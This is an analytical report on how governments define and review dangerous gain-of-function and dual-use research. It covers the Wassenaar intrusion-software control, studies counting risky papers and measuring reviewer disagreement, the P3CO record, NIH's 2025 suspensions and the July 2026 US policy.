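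Some evidence suggests that data matters this much. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks about viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal found that further training on such data restored part of Evo 2's ability. But the higher levels rest on the assumption that experimental measurements of what viruses do are especially useful to a model. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if such predictions worked well in general.

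*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises US research policy for asking scientists whether a more infectious pathogen is "reasonably anticipated", which it considers too vague for people without the right expertise. Yet each of its own upper levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Its remedy is an independent Pathogen Data Board that would turn the levels into objective rules, naming virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would make the first classification, a committee would check it by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The board would thus use outcomes to decide what to list, and scientists would follow the list. That seems a sensible division of labour, as long as the board keeps revising the list. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

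### The control on intrusion software

Most complaints about technique-based definitions are that they miss things. A control on hacking tools had the opposite problem.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. In December 2013 its 41 members added items related to "intrusion software" to the lists. Companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists, and the members wanted to restrict that trade.

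The members defined intrusion software by how it works. The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, if it also either extracted or changed data, or altered a program's normal path to run instructions from outside. The controls applied to the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software, and to the technology for developing it. The members exempted a few kinds of program, such as debuggers.

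The definition accurately describes spyware, but it also describes much of what security researchers write. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program, called an exploit, that gets past a device's protections and makes the device run outside instructions. The researcher then explains the exploit to the company that can repair the flaw, and that company may well be in another country. Under the new control, that explanation could be a technology export that needed a licence. An attacker and a defender may use the same code, so no description of the code, however precise, can distinguish between them.

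When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the control in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, many from security companies and researchers who feared this. The department did not adopt the rules, and the United States went back to negotiate. That year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have demonstrated new flaws in phones, because export licences were difficult to handle. The definition did cover Hacking Team, an Italian company whose spyware was one of the reasons for concern, but the Italian government granted it a broad export licence, which it revoked in 2016.

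In December 2017 the members narrowed the control. They limited one part to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". These exemptions depend on purpose, so the same exploit may need a licence when a company sells it to a police force but not when a researcher sends it to the manufacturer so that the flaw can be fixed. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

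A purpose test works better here than it would for pathogens, because an exporter knows who is receiving the information, and a manufacturer repairing its own product is easy to recognise. But the exemption covers only exchanges with people responsible for fixing the problem, so a researcher who wants to send an unpublished exploit to a friend abroad for a second opinion may still need legal advice first.

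## Studies that count risky research and test its reviewers

A few researchers have tried to measure directly how much risky biology a definition misses and how well reviewers judge what it catches. The history of drug, crop and software rules doesn't show either, only how people respond when lawmakers change a definition. Some researchers have counted published papers or surveyed scientists, and their figures suggest that the usual labels and lists leave out a good deal of relevant work. Others have asked several people to judge the same projects and found that even experienced reviewers often disagree about outcomes.

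### Why one count produced both 145 and 15

Godbold and colleagues quote two very different totals from their search for dangerous gain-of-function research. They began with PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. After removing duplicates and very short abstracts, they had 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. They used software to set aside about 14,750 papers that contained words typical of human genetics, such as "tumor", and never mentioned a microbe. They checked the remaining 5,346 by hand, starting with the titles and reading further when a paper looked relevant.

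| Stage of the count | Papers |
|---|---|
| "Gain of function" in the title or abstract | 20,099 |
| Left after removing human genetics | 5,346 |
| Appear to concern dangerous work | 145 |
| Of those, experiments | 86 |
| Experiments on something other than drug resistance | 39 |
| Judged to be dangerous gain-of-function research | 15 |

The 145 papers appeared to concern at least one of the seven outcomes in US policy, but 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. Another 47 were experiments on drug resistance. In most of those, researchers were explaining how microbes found in nature had become resistant and hadn't made anything more dangerous. Godbold and colleagues judged that 15 of the other 39 experiments were dangerous gain-of-function research. The total of 145 reflects how often people use the phrase when they write about dangerous work. They use it for a dangerous experiment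 in about one paper in 1,340.

Even the smaller total of 15 papers is open to argument. It includes none of the five drug-resistance papers in which researchers produced resistance in the laboratory, which is arguably one of the seven outcomes. The 15 papers cited in the conclusion also differ slightly from the 15 in the results, with two papers on toxins removed and more on bacteria. And Godbold and colleagues applied the seven outcomes without the further condition that the work could seriously harm society. Few reviewers would say that of one of the 15 experiments, in which researchers gave ordinary yeast an ability that helps another fungus cause disease and tested the yeast on human cells in a dish.

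The count shows that an agent list can miss nearly all the work that produces a listed outcome. Twelve of the experiments in the results involved bacteria or viruses, and none used a select agent. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 would have covered none of them, because every agent on the DURC list was also a select agent. It is less clear whether an agent list misses much serious danger, since some of these outcomes were as minor as the one in yeast.

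### Work that nobody calls gain of function

Godbold and colleagues had separately collected 62 papers in which a microbe gained a disease-related ability from another species. Most of them also met the definition of dangerous work. The exceptions were experiments in which the microbe gained only the ability to stick to a host's cells, which isn't enough to cause disease. Only a dozen of the 62 papers used the phrase "gain of function", so a search for that phrase would have missed about four-fifths of them.

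Much of this research concerns tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium requires high containment and takes about three weeks to form a visible colony, while a harmless relative takes three days. Researchers therefore study individual abilities of the dangerous species in the harmless one, partly to avoid the cost and delay of the stricter rules. Critics of lists warn about this kind of switch, but here it probably makes the work safer. Read literally, an outcome-based definition would flag the safer experiment because a harmless microbe has gained a harmful ability. Reviewers would need the condition about consequences for society to exempt it.

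*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, searched for the research itself rather than the phrase "gain of function". The team trained software to recognise papers in which researchers had made a pathogen stronger or weaker, and identified about 7,000 published between 2000 and mid-2022. Specialists then read 488 of them closely. The reported percentages imply that about half of the 7,000 papers, or more than 3,000, involved making a pathogen stronger in some way.

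That is far more than the 86 experimental papers that Godbold and colleagues found by searching for the phrase, though the two counts measure different things. Schuerger and colleagues included any strengthening of a pathogen, such as adapting a virus to infect mice for drug testing. About two-thirds of the papers they read involved pathogens that call for only moderate containment, and fewer than 1 per cent involved pathogens that need the highest level. Searching for "gain of function" misses too much of the relevant work, but a rule covering every experiment that strengthens a pathogen would include thousands of fairly ordinary ones.

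Schuerger and colleagues also found that researchers had used serial passage in 21 per cent of the papers. Serial passage means growing a pathogen through repeated rounds of infection so that it changes. It needs only basic laboratory equipment, and a rule about gene editing or synthetic DNA doesn't cover it. The share was 42 per cent among papers where researchers only strengthened a pathogen and 10 per cent among those where they only weakened one. A definition based on gene editing or synthetic DNA therefore misses a larger share of the work that worries people than the overall figure suggests.

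These percentages are approximate. When specialists checked the software's selections, 58 per cent fitted the definition, and the software had found about 80 per cent of the papers it should have. Some researchers also combine serial passage with genetic engineering, as Fouchier's team did with bird flu. A rule about engineering would still cover that work, so the share that such a rule misses is probably somewhat lower than the share that used serial passage.

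### The survey behind the two-thirds figure

The 2009 survey that Millett and colleagues cite comes from *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* by the National Research Council, which ran it with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). More than two-thirds of the scientists who reported dual-use work fell outside the later DURC policy. They answered between August and October 2007, more than four years before the policy existed, so somebody later had to match their answers to its terms.

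The survey can be matched to the DURC policy only roughly. It asked whether people had ever worked with select agents, but the policy covered just 15 agents and toxins. It also asked whether their current research included any of seven types of experiment, which closely resemble the outcomes later written into the policy. According to *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), a news release about the results, fewer than half of those who reported dual-use work placed it in any of the seven types.

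The two-thirds figure is therefore weaker evidence against agent lists than it appears, because more than half of these scientists had already said their work fell outside the seven outcomes before anyone asked about agents. Replacing the DURC policy with a purely outcome-based one would still have left out most of the work they reported. Perhaps the outcomes don't cover some worrying research, or perhaps many of the scientists used "dual-use potential" loosely. The survey data are not enough to tell which.

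The sample was also weak. The organisers invited 10,000 of the roughly 24,000 AAAS life scientists whose email addresses they had. Of those invited, 16 per cent completed the questionnaire and another 4 per cent answered part of it. People who worked with dangerous organisms may have been more likely to reply. The committee in charge particularly doubted the answers to the two questions that matter most here. It suspected that some people hadn't read the long, technical introduction to the seven types of experiment. It also found the number who claimed experience with select agents "very difficult to explain" unless people had misunderstood the question or the sample was biased. It advised readers to treat the survey as a source of hypotheses.

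### How many warnings would be right

None of these counts measures how well a review would pick out the dangerous projects. Because dangerous projects are rare, even a good review flags mostly harmless ones. In an invented example where 20 of 5,000 proposals are dangerous, a review that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others finds 18 dangerous projects and raises 249 false alarms. Only about 7 per cent of its flags are right, and reviewers would be doing well to be that accurate. To make half the flags right without missing more dangerous projects, they would have to cut the rate of false alarms to less than 0.4 per cent.

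Adding another review is easier. If a separate group examines the 267 flagged projects with the same accuracy, it keeps about 16 of the dangerous ones and 12 of the harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are right. But the number of dangerous projects missed doubles from two to about four. The calculation also assumes that the two groups make unrelated mistakes. If both groups flag the same harmless projects, the second review removes fewer false alarms.

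Misses are much harder to measure than false alarms. Under the July 2026 policy, the national review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose applicants say the rules don't apply. In this example, it could examine at most about 1,180 of the 4,733 unflagged proposals, two of which are dangerous. The chance that a random quarter includes neither is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, so an audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that scientists were reporting everything they should.

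### Three specialists and 22 virus papers

The calculation assumes that someone knows which projects are dangerous, but specialists sometimes disagree even after the experiment is over. Godbold and colleagues chose three people, each with at least 15 years' experience in virology or biodefence, to judge 22 papers in which researchers had altered viruses. The three agreed that nine papers met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and that six did not, but they disagreed about the other seven.

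On average, any two of the three agreed about 79 per cent of the time. If they had voted at random, with the same overall share of yes votes, they would have agreed about 51 per cent of the time. They were clearly applying some shared standard, but the 79 per cent probably overstates their agreement. The most experienced of the three assessed each paper first and the others then said whether they agreed, which made it easy for them to go along with a colleague. One paper also appears twice in the results with almost the same description, once with a unanimous vote and once with a split one, which may be a clerical error.

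The comments on the split votes suggest that evaluators disagreed about how to apply the definition as well as about biology. In one experiment, researchers seem to have expected their change to help a virus suppress the immune system, but it didn't. The lead evaluator pointed to what they had expected, but two of the three evaluators voted that the work didn't qualify. In another, researchers added parts of a highly virulent strain to a harmless one. The lead evaluator thought nobody would expect the result to be worse than the virulent strain, and the vote was again two to one against. The first dispute is about whether expectations or results count, and the second is about which parent to compare a hybrid with, as in the Boston University case. Rule-writers could settle both by wording the definition more carefully.

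### The Stanford and iGEM experiment

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, ran a larger test using four real projects from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams design and build biological systems. They chose projects that had raised some concern but were varied enough that they expected each to get a different assessment. The projects' subjects were insects that carry organisms or material, unusual building blocks for proteins, escape from the immune system, and psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug. None involved an agent or outcome that would have required a DURC review under US rules.

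Between July and November 2021, 18 people with experience of reviewing such work and 49 recent iGEM students assessed up to four projects each. For each one, they read a four- to eight-page packet based on the team's safety form. They answered questions adapted from the US government's guide to DURC reviews, rated the overall risk from 1 to 5, and considered eight possible responses, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

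On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the scale's five points. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to agree with one another more than students did, because experts shared more knowledge and experience, but found no sign that they did.

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Average risk rating for the psilocybin project | 1.80 | 3.50 |
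| Responses recommended per project, out of eight | 2.43 | 3.61 |
| Average estimate of how much synthetic biology has DURC potential | 46% | 48% |
| Share who thought synthetic biologists too cautious | 0% | 29% |

The fourth row gives averages, but individual experts' estimates ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, even though everyone had the government's definition of DURC in front of them. The experts may have disagreed partly about the word "potential", because anyone who takes it literally can find some in nearly any experiment. Greene and colleagues think that most synthetic biology has little or no such potential.

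The experts also disagreed about what to do. Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60 per cent of the eight possible responses. For the six milder ones, such as better security or more monitoring, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected if each had answered yes or no at random. They agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether to change or stop a project, largely because few of them wanted to do either.

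### What individual ratings imply for committees

Universities normally use committees for these decisions, and US policy at the time required at least five members. Two of the eight experts who considered whether to stop the insect project supported stopping it. If a quarter of all experts share that view, the chance that a random committee of five includes none of them is (1 − 0.25)^5, or about 24 per cent. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is about 51 per cent. Similar projects might therefore face a serious challenge at one university and none at another.

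The direction of this argument is convincing, but the numbers are very uncertain. With only eight experts, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share who would stop the insect project runs from about 3 to 65 per cent, so the chance of a committee without a sceptic could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 85 per cent. Greene and colleagues also counted people as supporting a response if they thought the team should "seriously consider" it, so some of these sceptics may not have insisted on stopping the project.

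Actual committees would probably vary less than the individuals did. Members can pool what they know and ask the researchers for missing details, which some reviewers in the experiment wanted to do. The projects were also borderline, because iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous pathogens and Greene and colleagues left out projects that raised no concern. But members of a group that already agrees can make one another more certain. Greene and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that university committees approve nearly everything.

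Nobody knows the correct ratings for these four projects, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. It also did not directly test an outcome-based trigger, because the reviewers rated each project's overall risk, including who might misuse it and how. People may agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether an experiment is likely to make a virus spread more easily. But the 2026 policy also requires a judgement about serious consequences for society, which is much closer to the overall rating these reviewers gave.

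### Ways to reduce disagreement

Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers more shared information, such as how often projects of a given kind succeed, what each precaution costs, and how many people have the skills to misuse the result. They would also define the scope more clearly. Experts and students may have differed so much over psilocybin because some people counted illegal drugs as a dual-use problem and others didn't, and a sentence in the instructions could have settled that.

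They also want reviewers to write down what harm they fear and how it would happen, and to record their own opinions before the group discussion. This seems worth doing even if it doesn't produce agreement, because it would show whether people disagree about the biology or about how much risk to accept. Adding more questions may not help much on its own. The students rated each project before and after answering the government guide's long set of questions, and their average rating didn't change.

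When reviewers do agree, officials could make their recommendation a standing rule. For example, more than 80 per cent of the assessments of the psilocybin project recommended better security, so officials could require it by default for projects involving psychoactive drugs. Adopting many such rules would gradually rebuild a list, but one based on what reviewers had learned from real projects.

Disagreement about values is harder to remove. Greene and colleagues suggest following US nuclear regulation, where officials choose a level of risk that nearly everyone would accept and require enough precautions to stay below it. They concede that the risks of misused research are far harder to calculate than those of a reactor accident. Their most practical suggestion may be to make precautions cheaper, because a committee can adopt a precaution that costs almost nothing without agreeing on how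 dangerous the project is.

### What the people applying the rules say

Biosafety staff at universities have described the same problem. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the US policy due to take effect the following May. Many objected that the drafters had left the important words undefined. One asked, "How on earth are you defining 'reasonably'?" and raised the same objection to "directly". Others objected to "highly" and even "pandemic", since the common cold spreads everywhere and nobody wants to regulate it as a pandemic threat.

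Millett and colleagues point out that a "reasonably anticipated" result could mean one that wouldn't surprise the researcher, or one whose absence would be surprising. An experiment with a one-in-five chance of making a virus more transmissible probably counts under the first reading but not the second, so two careful committees could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether the policy applied. One workshop participant suggested borrowing the graded levels of confidence that intelligence agencies use, which would at least make such differences visible.

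Participants also worried that the rules covered too much. One said that researchers at the university altered the host range of ordinary laboratory microbes "all the time", and that reviewing every case would be a lot of work. The complaint applies more strongly to the 2026 policy, which keeps altered host range as an outcome but has no agent list to narrow it. Many people at the workshop most wanted real examples, with an explanation of what had worried officials about each. These would help staff explain the rules to scientists, who are more likely to cooperate if they see the point of the paperwork.

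The workshop is better evidence of what confused people than of how often they would have made mistakes, because the organisers invited participants through professional networks and nobody had yet applied the policy. Schuerger and colleagues' survey of researchers also found complaints about vague definitions, but only 14 people answered it, about 4 per cent of those invited. Godbold and colleagues, however, cite reports of the same trouble in practice, with both scientists and NIH's own policy office struggling to apply the 2025 order's seven outcomes consistently in the year that NIH suspended some projects under it.

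Few participants thought that returning to a list would solve the problem. One said that people need the guidance a list provides, but that "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". Under the earlier DURC policies, whether unlisted work was reviewed seems to have depended on the institution. At an international workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), one participant said that some US institutions used the DURC list as a starting point and screened a wider range of projects. Because these institutions had someone responsible for the subject, scientists could also raise concerns about work that the policy didn't cover. But universities that worked with none of the listed agents might have no review committee, so a scientist there who was worried about a project on an unlisted organism had no obvious person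 to ask.

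## How outcome-based review has worked in practice

US officials have a limited record of using outcome-based definitions of dangerous research. The P3CO framework of 2017 and President Trump's order of May 2025 both defined it by its results, without a list of agents. The health department reviewed four projects in seven years under P3CO, while NIH suspended about 40 in little more than two months under the 2025 order.

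### How a proposal reached P3CO review

A proposal came to P3CO review only after experts had judged whether it was good science. If an agency then wanted to fund it, the agency's staff had to decide whether it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Most such work fell to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH. A programme officer at NIAID looked for relevant proposals and a committee decided which to refer for review, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the framework.

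The department's review group could examine only what an agency referred to it. It applied eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The funder didn't have to follow its advice.

NIAID's committee could also resolve a case before referring it. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a later audit, explains that the committee could suggest that researchers go to departmental review, change or remove the part that required it, or submit a new proposal. If a scientist dropped the risky experiment at this stage, the case would not appear in the count of reviews, even though the framework had arguably worked.

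### Four reviews in seven years

Two of the four projects were bird flu studies that NIH had funded before October 2014, when a funding pause stopped the risky parts. NIH referred them to the review group in 2018 and released the money in 2019, according to ASPR. The researchers therefore waited more than four years to do work that experts had already judged worthwhile, though most of the wait came before P3CO existed. Only two other projects reached the group, one in 2019 and one in 2024.

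The record is short, and official accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported that the review group found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen. ASPR now says the group found the pathogen-enhancing part unacceptable as proposed. Outsiders can't check either account, because the department doesn't release proposals for work it didn't fund.

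So few reviews could mean that few people proposed work that met P3CO's narrow definition. CDC told GAO that it doesn't usually fund research of this kind, and ASPR refuses to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the health department was the only part of the government to set up a P3CO review. It was also the only one to report funding any work that needed it. Some virologists may have lost interest after a three-year pause.

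The small number of referrals could also mean that officials failed to refer projects they should have. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents on the DURC list. Most people who work with a dangerous organism aren't trying to make it more dangerous, so the gap between that figure and the four referrals is weak evidence that officials missed projects. The 2014 pause is a closer comparison, because NIH identified 21 projects or awards that included the kind of experiments it stopped. The pause had a wider scope than P3CO, so 21 is too high an estimate of how many projects should have been referred under P3CO, but it suggests that such work wasn't extremely rare.

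One disputed case shows how a project could stay out of review. EcoHealth Alliance's partners in Wuhan made hybrid bat coronaviruses that could infect human cells. Some critics think NIH should have stopped this work under the pause and later referred it under P3CO. Others answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the hybrids had gained nothing. NIH, which was funding the work, also decided whether anyone else should review it, and reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes emails in which an NIH committee vetted the proposal informally, and calls this weak oversight.

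Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many proposals NIAID's committee considered, how many it persuaded researchers to change, and how many it let through. GAO found that the department doesn't publish such totals, though ASPR and CDC officials favoured releasing some. The number is probably small mostly because the definition is narrow, and partly because some borderline projects stayed with the funder.

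### What GAO found about "reasonably anticipated"

GAO concluded in January 2023 that the department couldn't be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal, mainly because nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean either that a result was more likely than not or that it was certain. Department and CDC officials agreed the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance for applying them, instructing staff to include doubtful cases. The framework referred readers to examples in a 2016 report, but GAO found that these repeated the definition without making it more specific.

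GAO recommended that the department set a standard for the phrase. By December 2025, almost three years later, the department hadn't done so.

Officials could have avoided much of this by providing the graded levels of confidence or the real examples that people at the 2024 biosafety workshop asked for. A vague standard usually becomes clearer as people see how officials apply it, but they could see little of how officials applied P3CO. The department didn't explain how the review group applied its criteria, and it kept the members' names secret because staff had received threats. That is a decent reason to withhold names, but the department didn't publish the members' qualifications either, so GAO couldn't judge whether the group had the right expertise.

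The same audit found that listing an organism can also cause problems. Officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list would have burdened hospitals and diagnostic laboratories with reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law let the department waive those requirements in an emergency, but for at most 60 days. An outcome-based rule can cover experiments that make such a virus more dangerous without regulating clinics that only test for it.

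### The advisory board's recommendations

Nine days after GAO's report, the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, discussed its own draft. The board found P3CO's definitions too narrow (NSABB, 2023). It wanted review to cover pathogens likely to become either moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, no longer requiring both. A pathogen would still have to pose a severe threat to public health or national security.

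The board also said that reviewers should consider what an experiment might produce, not the method it uses. It therefore wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast route for urgent projects. It called the DURC policies' reliance on a list "inherently less adaptive" and proposed that universities review work with any pathogen or toxin that could produce one of the seven effects. It acknowledged that this meant extra work for universities already reviewing such research. It did not go as far as recommending review of computer modelling.

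The board used "reasonably anticipated" twice in one sentence of its proposed wording but did not define the phrase. It did ask for more guidance, and for a government office to help universities apply the definition consistently.

Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported the reaction in the New York Times. Tom Inglesby, who had criticised the Food and Drug Administration's reading of P3CO, welcomed the wording and said, "The outcome is what matters." The virologist Angela Rasmussen asked, "Who decides what's reasonable, and who decides what's anticipated?" Some virologists argued that the only way to judge the threat is to look at the method, such as whether researchers are adapting a virus to grow in a dish or in a mosquito. The method is often the best evidence of what will happen, but reviewers can use it under an outcome-based definition too. The board objected to letting the method decide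 whether a review takes place.

NIH published the final report, with some changes, by early March 2023. In May 2024, officials issued a policy, since abandoned, that merged the two review systems as the board had advised.

### The suspensions of 2025

After the president's order of May 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The director's office asked NIAID which projects could meet the order's definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous.

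NIH's leaders objected. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the staff had "inappropriately" made this assessment. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH had suspended by July. It cites a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe, and a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which he flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. 虎嗅网 puts the number of suspended awards at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis.

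The staff and their leaders seem to have been answering different questions. Memoli wanted every project that might meet the definition, while the staff gave him only those they thought did. A broad list is right for choosing what to examine, because a careful second look can clear the harmless projects. But NIH used the broad list to stop work, a decision that needs a narrower one.

NIH could defend this by saying that the pause was temporary and that the staff who fund research shouldn't be the only people to clear it. After the EcoHealth dispute, that concern is reasonable. The defence would be stronger if a prompt review had followed, but the 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, more than a year later. Under the US government's new policy, the suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review system.

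### Why officials flagged tuberculosis research

Twelve of the 22 tuberculosis awards were listed because of one outcome in the order, that of making an agent resistant to useful drugs or better at escaping detection. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others were meant to weaken the bacterium.

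There is a case for flagging some of this work. A scientist who produces a resistant strain to study it has still conferred resistance, and an outcome-based definition is meant to apply regardless of intent. Tuberculosis spreads through the air and kills more than a million people a year. If a laboratory planned to make a strain that few remaining drugs could treat, most people would want someone to review the plan first.

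Critics replied that drug-resistant tuberculosis is already common in nature, so a resistant laboratory strain adds little to the danger. The disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. The techniques are decades old, and all the awards had passed peer review and checks on biological hazards. Treatment Action Group added that tuberculosis itself is the bigger danger, and that suspending the research makes the disease harder to fight.

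These replies are about whether the results could have serious consequences for society, which the order also required. They don't deny that some of the projects could produce a listed outcome. Reviewers who apply only the seven outcomes will flag a good deal of tuberculosis research, most of which they would clear if they took the condition about consequences seriously. The critics seem right about most of these projects, and certainly about studies meant to weaken the bacterium. 虎嗅网 also mentions antibody research that was suspended despite having no direct connection to a pathogen, and that suspension is hard to defend under any reading of the order.

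The tuberculosis bacterium was not on the DURC list of 15 agents, so the older policies would not have covered any of this work.

### The procedures of the 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy changes who makes each decision. The lead scientist first states in writing whether the project is covered. A designated university official must also certify that the application is accurate.

If the answer is "possibly", the scientist and a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency then wants to fund the project, the full assessment and plan go to the national review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The agency makes the final decision. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, describes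 these reviews as "independent, top-down assessments".

This fixes two weaknesses of P3CO. First, the funder's staff no longer control everything the reviewers see, because agencies must send the national body the attestations for all proposals they are considering. The body can audit these attestations, including those where the scientist answered "no". Second, the body must provide its members' names and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would give scientists some decided cases to learn from.

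An urgent review should take no more than 30 days. Agency heads may request one for an emergency or for national security, but only if the project's potential benefits exceed its risks, so they must judge beforehand roughly what the review is meant to determine.

The penalties encourage people to report too much. A scientist who wrongly answers "possibly" loses some months, but one who wrongly answers "no" risks losing funding for five years, the same penalty as for failing to report a dangerous result. The university can lose its funding too. Every award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This is the language of the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for three times its losses. University lawyers will therefore advise scientists to answer "possibly" whenever there is any doubt.

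That could overload the national body. NIH suspended or flagged about 200 projects in 2025. If that many need review each year and each review takes the full 90 days, about 50 will be under review at any time. The P3CO group handled four projects in seven years. Reviewers with 50 open cases might clear the easy ones quickly, or they might miss the 90-day target, which isn't binding.

### The rollout

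The drafters set a series of deadlines, counted from July 20, 2026.

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | The national review body |
| November 17, 2026 | Guidance from funding agencies to universities, and lists of foreign countries, institutions and people of concern |
| January 16, 2027 | University committees, designated officials and new terms in awards |

The policy also gives departments until January 16 to issue guidance, so it isn't entirely clear which deadline they must meet. A university that waits for that guidance might not receive it until the day its own committee has to be ready.

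In early December, seven weeks after the deadline for the review body, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy. It wrote that a federally funded research centre would run the body, to keep it independent, and that more details would follow "at a later date". The suspended projects can't restart until the body is working, so the delay holds up even projects that reviewers would clear quickly.

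### How people received the policy

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the policy fulfilled a promise of strong and transparent oversight. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he emphasised that the government had for the first time explicitly banned dangerous gain-of-function research, which he said could endanger American lives. The policy includes several things that critics of weak enforcement had asked for, such as a reviewer separate from the funder, coverage of every pathogen and real penalties.

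Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told journalists in a report carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology describes experiments that raise safety concerns as "an extremely small subset" of gain-of-function work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. If so, requiring every life scientist to sign a statement is a burdensome way to find a few projects, though signing takes little time when the answer is obvious.

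Marc Lipsitch, who does not oppose strict rules, worries that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, and the record supports his concern. Officials have already read one outcome test so narrowly that almost nothing came up for review, and another so broadly that they stopped research meant to weaken a pathogen.

Specialists also disagree about how much the lost research matters. Of the eight GAO interviewed, seven said that the riskier kind of gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven knew of no outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, while one blamed it for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The group was small and not chosen to be representative, so its answers can't settle the dispute.

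GAO's own definition for that study shows the difficulty. It covered any change to a microbe's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. GAO therefore included experiments on self-spreading vaccines designed to protect African wildlife from Ebola, even though the experiments didn't make Ebola more likely to reach people.

### Which faults come from defining research by outcome

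Much of the jump from four reviews to 40 suspensions came from a change in the definition, so politics alone doesn't explain it. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis would normally have fallen outside P3CO, but the 2025 order named drug resistance as an outcome. Officials could narrow that wording without going back to a list.

Other faults came from how agencies ran the reviews. P3CO depended on the funder's own staff to refer projects, and its review group worked largely in secret. In 2025, NIH suspended projects before it had anyone ready to review them again. A list-based policy run in the same way would have had the same problems. The 2014 pause applied to three named kinds of virus, and two of the projects it stopped could not resume until 2019.

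Political interference is more closely tied to the type of definition. Officials can change what an outcome test covers without changing its wording. A list can't stop a determined government either, since a president can add any organism to it, but universities can see and check the addition. In 2025 NIAID's staff and NIH's leaders applied the same order to the same grants and within weeks produced different lists of covered grants. If NIH published both lists with the staff's reasons, other scientists could see which disagreements were about biology and which were about how much risk to accept.
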